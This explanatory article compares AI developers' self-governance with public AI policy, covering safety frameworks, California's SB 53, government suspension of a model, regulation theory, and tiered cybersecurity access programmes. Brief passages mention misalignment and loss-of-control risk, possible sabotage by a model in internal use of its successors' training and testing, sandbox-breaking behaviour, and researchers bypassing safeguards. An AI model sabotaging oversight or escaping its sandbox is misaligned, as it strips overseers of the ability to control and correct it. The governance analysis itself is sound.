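# Lab-level AI governance and public AI policy: why they are treated as distinct, and whether it matters

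## What are lab-level governance and public AI policy?

Lab-level governance is the set of rules, decision procedures and oversight bodies that a company training artificial intelligence (AI) models sets up for itself. Public AI policy is the set of laws, regulations and other official acts that public authorities use to govern AI. The two overlap in governing frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. People in the field call a company that trains such models a developer or, in an older and looser usage, a lab.

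A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and do many other tasks. It acquires these abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand. During training, software processes an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey by over 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

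Few developers can afford that. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has several, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, and France has Mistral. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level of capability", and they have mostly based it on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25, a tenth as many, according to CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre. The amount of computation is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

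The debate concerns severe harms, chiefly help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because tests demonstrated the danger rather than failing to rule it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on that model's tests and behaviour, records that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

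Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities this would require. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

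### Five questions that separate the two

The main forms of lab-level governance are structured access, safety frameworks and board oversight. Under structured access, people use a model through a service the developer controls and don't receive its weights, so the developer can still refuse a customer or block a request. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risk. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. Board oversight gives a company's directors, sometimes together with a separate trust, the power to question or overrule its executives.

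Lab-level governance and public AI policy differ in who has authority over a rule, not in where the rule applies. A company can make rules for customers in other countries, and a government can regulate what happens inside a lab. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that treats labs and states as separate actors with their own levers, includes "lab-level safety practices" in a list of things that new public policy might establish. Five questions help identify who has authority over a rule: who writes it, whom it binds, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and who can change it.

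Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is a good example of lab-level governance because it spells out its own procedures. SB 53 can serve as an example of public policy.

| | Lab-level: the policy of Anthropic | Public: the law of the State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose it; the board approves it | The state legislature |
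| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic alone, by its own choice | Every developer above the computing threshold, with heavier duties for those with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Who checks? | Staff, the board, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer that the company commissions | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue |
| What follows a breach? | Internal investigation and correction, with notice to the board if the safety risk is material | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
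| Who can change it? | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legislature |

Anthropic's yearly outside review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The policy separately provides for outside experts to assess the company's reasoning about risk, but requires this only in narrow circumstances or when the trust requests it.

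A lab can change its own rules much faster than a government can change public policy. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A company can fix a bad rule within weeks, which CeSIA counts as an advantage of self-regulation, but it can loosen a rule that has become expensive just as quickly.

Lab-level governance and public policy overlap in the table's row on breaches. Under SB 53, a large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow that framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is well under 1% of the cost of developing a leading model, so on its own it is unlikely to influence a developer much. The European penalties that CeSIA describes increase with the company's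 size, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The five questions also help identify documents that look like public policy but are not. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies (the five American developers and the chip maker Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House. Each company committed to run internal controls, have an internal team test them, bring in an outside auditor, and give the results to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, it creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* classes it as still effectively industry self-regulation, which seems right even though the president signed it. The government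 is nevertheless putting real pressure on the companies. On December 3 officials met them and announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists: an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of December, and a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027.

### Who decides at each stage of a model's life

A frontier model passes through up to five stages: the decision to train it, internal deployment (use inside the company that built it), limited access for chosen outsiders, general release, and withdrawal. In the United States, the developer makes the decision at each stage unless a public authority steps in. Mythos Preview is a good example of the early stages, and a later Anthropic model is an example of the rest.

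**Training.** Anthropic decided to train Mythos Preview, and under its policy such decisions rest with the chief executive and the safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. SB 53 imposes duties on a developer once it starts training above the threshold, but doesn't require it to apply for permission. Developers save and test versions of a model during training, so they can reconsider the decision partway and stop. When early signs pointed to very strong capabilities in Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a check before the next stage and continued training.

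**Internal deployment.** The company arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so for any model. The review was meant to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public learned of it from the system card. Outsiders see little of this stage. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require the public report that a release requires. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

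In April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic chose the organisations and wrote the terms, which restrict them to cybersecurity work. An executive order of June 2 provides for federal officials to have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The arrangement is voluntary for developers, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary.

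**General release.** Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. On June 9 it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a few trusted partners. Government bodies in the United States and Britain had helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand, but Anthropic made the decision to release. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time of release, but does not require an official's approval.

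A developer normally decides when to withdraw a model. But three days after the June release, the US government, citing national security, used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had trained a new filter against the bypass technique, and access resumed the next day.

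That account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, also relies on what the company said. But a public authority clearly did force off the market a model that its developer considered safe to sell. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment, the stage that public rules otherwise regulate least. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

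Withdrawal was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model once it is released.

### Preventing a model and preventing its release

Rules can stop a developer from building a dangerous model, in which case no weights exist. They can also stop the developer from deploying it, in which case the weights sit on the company's servers and the question is who gets to use them. Anthropic restricted the deployment of Mythos Preview. It finished the model, used it and shared it with partners, but withheld it from everyone else. The restriction was a judgement by executives, since a footnote in Anthropic's system card states that the company's safety framework did not require it.

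Which point matters more depends on the harm. Withholding a model works fairly well against an outsider who would have asked it for help with an attack, but less well against a thief who copies the weights. It does nothing by itself about harm that starts inside the company. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI systems to lie mostly there, where a model in heavy internal use could interfere with the training and safety testing of its successors. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has reason to care about the decision to train, and about internal use, well before the company considers release.

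Deciding whether to stop a model from being built is difficult because the decision rests on a forecast of its capabilities. A developer cannot test a model it has not trained, and Bengio and colleagues observe that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Testing partway through training reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Stopping a model also means losing its benefits. The abilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous were the same ones its partners were using to find and repair flaws in their own software.

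Companies have made promises about both developing and deploying models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. Anthropic's present commitment is narrower. The company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, but does not require such a review before the developer decides to start training.

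## Why are the two treated as separate subjects?

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), the first broad survey of how companies govern AI, treated the two together. It defined corporate governance as the ways in which corporations are "managed, operated, regulated, and financed", which includes regulation. It covered nine types of actor who can change what a company does with AI: managers, workers and investors inside the company, and partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments outside it.

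One of their running examples, the sale of facial recognition software to police, cannot be cleanly separated into corporate governance and public policy. Researchers found racial and gender biases in such systems, and San Francisco, Boston and other cities banned police from using them. After the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped supplying the software to police, and Microsoft repeatedly called for federal regulation.

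Baum and Schuett, two of the same authors, then argued for giving companies separate attention. In a post summarised by GCRI (the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group), they said that people concerned with AI's long-term effects had neglected corporate governance, though it was important and there was practical work to do. They had searched a forum where much of this community writes and found 45 results for AI and public policy and six for AI and corporate governance, three of them about their own work. They still regarded public policy as one way to improve corporate governance.

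Around 2022, people usually described the field as a spectrum from abstract research on strategy to applied work on policy. They distinguished companies from governments only at the applied end, as a choice of whom to persuade. By 2023, introductions to the field used this distinction as a main heading. They listed decision-making inside developers, tests of models, technical standards and norms for publishing research under industry, and legislation and executive action under government.

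*Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, sets out what each side can do. Developers can test their models, give a board authority to pause research, or tighten information security. Governments can license, ban, tax through liability, restrict exports or nationalise. But Maas also lists ways to influence a developer's decisions, and government regulation comes first. He also notes other ways to divide the work, including Sam Clarke's suggestion of sorting it by geographic hub or by "theories of victory", complete accounts of how things might turn out well.

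Textbooks divide AI governance by level. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, covers corporate, national and international approaches in turn, and Martinet (2024), in *Governance*, a chapter of CeSIA's textbook, calls them "layers of responsibility". This is a reasonable way to arrange a syllabus, but it makes it easy to study one layer without asking how the others affect it.

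### What is left of the reasons

The most obvious reason for the split in 2023 was that very little law applied to the decisions people in the field cared about. Cihon and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that European data protection, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law already covered many AI systems. But none of these laws governed whether a developer should train or release a frontier model, so anyone who wanted to affect that choice had to influence the developer.

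This reason mostly no longer applies, now that California and the European Union impose duties on frontier developers. It still partly applies in the United States, because a developer there doesn't need an official's approval to start training or to release a model.

The argument that AI development is concentrated in a few companies has held up better. Only about half a dozen companies could train the leading models in 2023, so a researcher who persuaded a few executives could change what the whole industry did. The cost of training still keeps the number small. But having so few companies also makes them easier for governments to deal with. The US Department of Agriculture has to oversee meat plants all over the country, whereas the White House could get the five main American developers to sign an accord on one day in September 2026. So although concentration is a good reason to study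 what happens inside these companies, it doesn't justify leaving governments out of the study.

Another reason is that the companies knew more than anyone else about what their models could do and what might go wrong. Academics publish substantially more AI papers than corporate researchers, according to Cihon and colleagues' later correction to the 2021 survey, which had claimed the opposite. But most of the knowledge that matters for governing frontier models isn't in papers. It concerns unreleased models and how staff use them, and there the companies are still well ahead, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. Government testers have narrowed the gap for models close to release, but much less for models at earlier stages.

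The two subjects probably remain separate today mainly because they require different skills. Someone working on lab practice may need to design a test for a dangerous capability or draft the powers of a board committee, for an audience of executives and safety staff. Someone working on legislation spends more time finding out who has authority over a bill and what they want. The lab jobs tend to be in San Francisco and the legislative jobs in Washington or Brussels, and people train for them separately. Gadinis's (2026) slides for a class on corporate AI law, for instance, cover mechanisms such as a company's legal form and who controls its board.

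Because the two groups train separately, each can miss what the other knows. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, complained that the policy debate over too much or too little regulation had overlooked corporate structure, including who gets a say in a company's decisions. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, argues that regulation depends on trust between a firm and its regulators, and that good internal governance builds that trust. Some lawyers treat the two subjects together. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, discusses the "external and internal governance" of corporate AI as one problem, reasoning that society has long experience of companies developing technologies that can improve lives and also do massive harm.

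The last reason was that companies could change a rule in weeks, while legislatures took years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the Act became law only in 2024, after ChatGPT had appeared and several developers had published safety frameworks. Legislatures are still slow, but other parts of government can sometimes act quickly. In June 2026, officials could cut off Anthropic's new models within days of their release because export controls already gave them the power. So whoever already has the authority to act can now move fastest, and sometimes that is a government.

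### Does a critic of lab governance belong to it?

Once "lab governance" had become a subject with its own courses, people began to disagree about what it included. One small argument took place in the comments on *Lab governance reading list*, a set of readings for a session run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses. The readings mostly covered what developers should do: test for dangerous capabilities, write scaling policies, make a structured argument that a system is safe before deploying it, and restrict what powerful models can do inside the company.

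One reader objected that the list needed at least one or two critics of the whole approach, such as people who regard much of lab governance as "safety-washing" (making a company look safer than it is). The reader also had in mind reporting on OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and on claims that lab leaders had misled policymakers. Another reader answered that most of this already counted as lab governance, which they understood as analysing labs' practices, policies and structures and suggesting improvements. On that definition, an attack on a scaling policy contributes to the field, and only the claim that advising labs is pointless because they ignore outside advice would be a criticism of the field itself. The second reader then partly withdrew the point, since research in a field can also criticise that field.

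The first reader replied with a useful distinction between two kinds of complaint. One is specific, such as that OpenAI has set one of its risk thresholds too high and should lower it. The other is that the entire effort will fail, because the policies are vague, companies will weaken them when they become inconvenient, and competition will push companies to break them. The reader placed the first complaint inside lab governance and the second outside, but admitted that the two blur in practice. The reader also said that people had made many specific complaints the year before, and that as the list grew, more of them came to doubt the whole approach.

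That observation is a good argument for keeping both kinds of criticism in one subject. If doubts about the approach build up from particular failures, the people who know about those failures are best placed to judge the approach. A field that admits only suggestions for improvement will conclude that labs should improve their policies, whatever the evidence. The 2021 survey did better, because alongside its advice to managers it raised the concern that published principles could appear to serve the public interest without doing so.

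Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reported a Harvard expert's view that corporate governance cannot handle the potentially catastrophic risks of AI and that public governance is inevitable. The expert specialises in corporate governance, so this view is hard to dismiss as a defence of their own field. But the claim concerns only what corporate governance can do alone, and scholars of regulation had been studying combinations of corporate and public governance for decades.

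### The older view from regulation theory

Scholars of regulation treat self-regulation and state regulation as the two ends of a range. Ogus (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation*, describes arrangements that run from private ordering with no recourse to law to rules that private bodies make under delegated powers and the state enforces. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that people should not be debating whether to choose free markets or government regulation. They held that some mixture of the two was inevitable and that good policy came from understanding how each affected the other.

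Their best-known mixture is enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite (1982) had proposed ten years earlier in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. His starting point was that governments can't afford enough inspectors. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. The parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. Company inspectors were often better trained, and they could do things the government had no legal power to do. One manager secretly gave the laboratory understrength samples to check whether his staff were reporting test results honestly.

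Braithwaite did not conclude that companies should regulate themselves. They were more capable of it than the government, he wrote, but not necessarily more willing. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money, and a few others, and management will commonly ignore recommendations that cost more than they bring in. His remedy kept the company's inspectors and changed what happened when management overruled them:

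1. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment. The agency can't approve anything below a minimum that the legislature has set.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough enough.
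4. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. Breaking the company's approved rules is an offence that the state can punish.

The fourth step is most clearly missing from lab-level governance as developers practise it. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, notice of a material breach goes to the company's own board. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a safety officer would have a legal duty to report outside the company, which would also give the officer a strong position in an argument with the chief executive.

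Ayres and Braithwaite placed this scheme in the middle of their "enforcement pyramid". A regulator starts with persuasion and self-regulation at the base, moves up to more intrusive measures if a company behaves badly, and comes back down if it behaves well. The regulator should rarely use the severe measures at the top, but their existence is supposed to make the gentler ones work.

Management-based regulation is a related but looser approach, with a clearer account of when to use it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided a company's activity into planning, acting and output. A government can intervene at the acting stage by requiring a particular technology, or at the output stage by limiting results, such as the amount of a pollutant. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the company to identify hazards, decide how to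 control them, monitor the controls and keep records.

Food safety shows how it works. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A processor has to chart every stage of production, list what could go wrong at each, and find the points where it can remove or reduce the danger. It sets a limit for each point, checks that the process stays within it, and writes down what it will do if the process doesn't. The company chooses the limits and methods and doesn't need the government's approval before starting. But inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the company in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food goes out.

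Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach makes most sense when the government can't easily measure the harm, which rules out limits on results, and when companies differ from one another or their technology keeps changing, which rules out a standard method. Frontier AI meets both conditions about as well as any industry could. A regulator can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a required safeguard can be out of date within a year. On this theory, the companies' superior knowledge is a reason for the state to make them use it, although in 2023 it seemed a reason to leave governance to the labs.

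A company's incentives determine whether a government must require planning, follow-through or both. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that has not yet planned compares the cost of planning, *C*, with the net gain it expects from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. Once it has a plan, it knows the actual net gain, *M*, which may be negative.

| Before planning | After planning | What the government needs to require |
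|---|---|---|
| *E(M)* > *C*: planning looks worthwhile | *M* > 0: the plan pays | Nothing |
| *E(M)* < *C*: planning looks like a waste | *M* > 0: the plan pays | Planning |
| *E(M)* > *C*: planning looks worthwhile | *M* < 0: the plan costs more than it brings in | Follow-through |
| *E(M)* < *C*: planning looks like a waste | *M* < 0: the plan costs more than it brings in | Both |

They thought the last row was the most common. The third can backfire, because if the government enforces only the plans that companies choose to write, a company can protect itself by writing none, or by writing one that commits it to very little. Voluntary safety frameworks have this problem whenever someone proposes to hold companies to them, which is one reason for a law such as California's to require companies both to write a framework and to follow it.

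American privacy regulation resembles the third row, and its record is discouraging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encourages companies to publish privacy policies and acts against those that break them. Facebook settled such a case in 2011, but Cihon and colleagues report that the violations continued, most notably with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Facebook settled again in 2019 for $5 billion, in a year when its profit was nearly $18.5 billion. Cihon and colleagues concluded that this kind of enforcement had been ineffective, and suggested that a company could see even that fine as a cost of doing business.

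Evidence from environmental regulation is somewhat better. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported doing at least some of what they had planned, though this is a low bar and the results were self-reported. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that such strategies can produce positive results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Anyone hoping to govern frontier AI mainly through mandatory planning has to explain why it would work better there, where the potential harms are larger and there is less agreement about what good management looks like.

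### Standards and testing by agreement

Some arrangements in AI governance belong to neither lab-level governance nor public policy. One example is technical standards, which set out an agreed way of doing something, such as managing risk or testing a system. *Advanced AI Governance* gives the bodies that write them their own category, separate from companies and states. Introductions to the field in 2023 had trouble classifying standards and put them under industry, because companies take such a large part in the drafting. They acknowledged that standards could equally have gone under government.

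A standard has features of both a lab's rule and a public one, judged by the five questions that separate them. Committees that include company experts write it, and companies can usually ignore it until a law or a contract refers to it. The European Union has asked its standards organisations to write standards for the AI Act, so engineers employed by the regulated companies can help decide what a public law means in practice. These standards matter to students of lab-level governance because companies exert a good deal of their influence through them, and to students of public policy because they contain much of what the Act requires.

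Government testing by agreement, such as the work on Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release or the early access in the June executive order, is even harder to classify. Officials test the model, as they would under a public rule, but the developer decides whether to give them access and can legally refuse.

How free a developer is to refuse a government request for access depends on what else the government can do. A developer that saw the government cut off Fable 5 may hesitate to refuse. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators can rely on persuasion when companies know they can also impose severe penalties. But their enforcement pyramid also needs intermediate steps, and a company must be able to move down it by behaving well. Anthropic had given the government's testers access, and the government still shut off its model.

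## How does structured access control who can use a model?

Structured access is a way to let outsiders use and study a model without giving them a copy of it. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, explained the idea in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. He proposed it as a middle course between the two obvious options for a developer with a powerful new model in the early 2020s. The developer could publish the weights, which would let outsiders study the model and build on it but also misuse it, or keep the model private, which would prevent anyone outside from benefiting from it or checking whether it was safe.

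Most of the debate at the time was about which pieces of research to publish. In *Structured Access*, the full version of the proposal, Shevlane (2022) argued that choosing what to publish gives a developer very little control. Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had a working chatbot. People with technical information tend to know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it however they like. They can also pass the information on, and the developer can't take it back.

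A developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file. To do this safely, the developer has to stop people from using the model in forbidden ways and from altering or copying it to escape the restrictions.

Developers can restrict use through the software or through the procedures around it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses. It could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Neither works for long if users have access to the weights, because they can retrain the model to do what the developer left out, or give copies to people the developer would have refused.

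Shevlane preferred a cloud service to software on the user's own machine. Researchers have tried to protect local copies, for instance by encrypting the weights or building a model so that its performance collapses if anyone changes it. He called this an uphill struggle. The developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer, and it can't be sure that a determined attacker won't recover the model. With a cloud service, the user has no copy to attack, and the developer can change the rules when it learns something new. Some products, such as self-driving cars, still need a local copy because they can't count on an internet connection.

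### The working parts

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals who want fewer blocked requests, gives an example of structured access in practice as of December 2026. Individuals must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who applicants are but not what they intend, so Anthropic asks for more when the work is riskier. A company that wants to run test attacks must show evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, since anyone who stole a verified customer's login would get that customer's privileges.

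Anthropic then puts approved users into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Organisations | Up to 75 |
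| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Usage rules apply in addition to the tiers. Anthropic forbids some activities for all users, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also limits approved users to their own organisation's systems unless it has separately approved a service for clients. Clients of such a service may not prompt the model themselves.

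Most of the moment-to-moment control comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually reaches only harmless material. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, the current public model, an older model normally answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

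This margin of safety also blocks some legitimate work, especially by security staff, because looking for a flaw in order to fix it resembles looking for one to exploit. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned to the market on July 1 blocked more harmless coding requests than the previous one. Anthropic has since loosened its safeguards. In early testing, it counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and it considers the new safeguards just as robust.

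Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the filters miss. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, so it can look for patterns across many requests that no single request would reveal. But some customers have exemptions under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, even when they use the verified tiers for internal work. Anthropic plans to monitor these customers automatically, using data stored on their own infrastructure, but that system isn't generally available yet. Until it is, Anthropic has to rely more on the filters to stop misuse by these customers.

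Finally, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or end a customer's access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But a developer can cut off a particular group of users only if it can identify them. In the June shutdown, Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones, so it had to cut off both.

### Access for outside researchers

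Shevlane wanted structured access to serve researchers as well as customers. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Developers could also give trusted researchers special logins, or let them study versions of a model saved during training. But the more a researcher can see of a model's internals, the easier the model becomes to copy.

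Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied this problem in 2023 by asking what access safety researchers needed. They classified the kinds of access, checked which kinds published safety research had relied on, and interviewed researchers. They found that a lack of access often held research back, but that needs varied widely between research areas. Someone measuring how often a model gives biased answers can mostly do so by sending it questions, whereas someone studying how it arrives at those answers needs to examine its internals. They recommended special research interfaces that would give each project the minimum access it needed.

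The verification programmes of 2026 offer little to the second kind of researcher. Approved users get a model that refuses less, which helps with security work but not with studying the model's internals. Testing before release goes deeper, but researchers have to be invited. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, were among those who tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it. A developer may choose good examiners, but outsiders have to trust that it did.

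### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners that would use the model to find and fix such flaws, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

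A head start helps defenders only if they can repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them, which was doubtful. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

Anthropic extended access to 150 more organisations in early June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the company was still ruling out a public release of Mythos-class models at that point because it lacked adequate safeguards. One week later, it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with filters, to the public. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that a wide release would depend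 on safeguards, but Anthropic also decided when those safeguards were good enough.

In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. In 2022, Shevlane had described this kind of arrangement, in which customers reach a powerful model through a narrow-purpose application. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

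Anthropic then opened the three tiers to applications and moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on October 6.

The present arrangement dates from November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Every tier of the cybersecurity programme includes Mythos 5.2, and a separate programme covers life sciences. In April about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use its more capable successor, with filters against offensive work. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two days.

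### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began with a broader approach. A week after Glasswing started, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a physical security key to sign in.

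OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced cybersecurity requests, such as bypassing a login system, its models completed under different access tiers. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with the normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, which removed the filters around the model. Removing the filters made little difference because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only in the Red tier, completed 95%. OpenAI designed the test, and it measures how often the models comply more than how useful they are to defenders, but the gap is large enough to show that removing a filter and changing a model have quite different effects.

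Under the rules that OpenAI published in November, Blue users can use the company's newer general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only with the standard safeguards. Red users get fewer refusals from these models, and need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model. Anthropic gives all its tiers the same top model and varies the safeguards, so a failed filter in its lowest tier could expose the model's full abilities, whereas OpenAI's lower tier has no access to its specialist models. The difference is limited, though, because both companies also sell very capable models to the public and rely on safeguards to make that acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the first Astra model, released in September, at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

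### What governments decided

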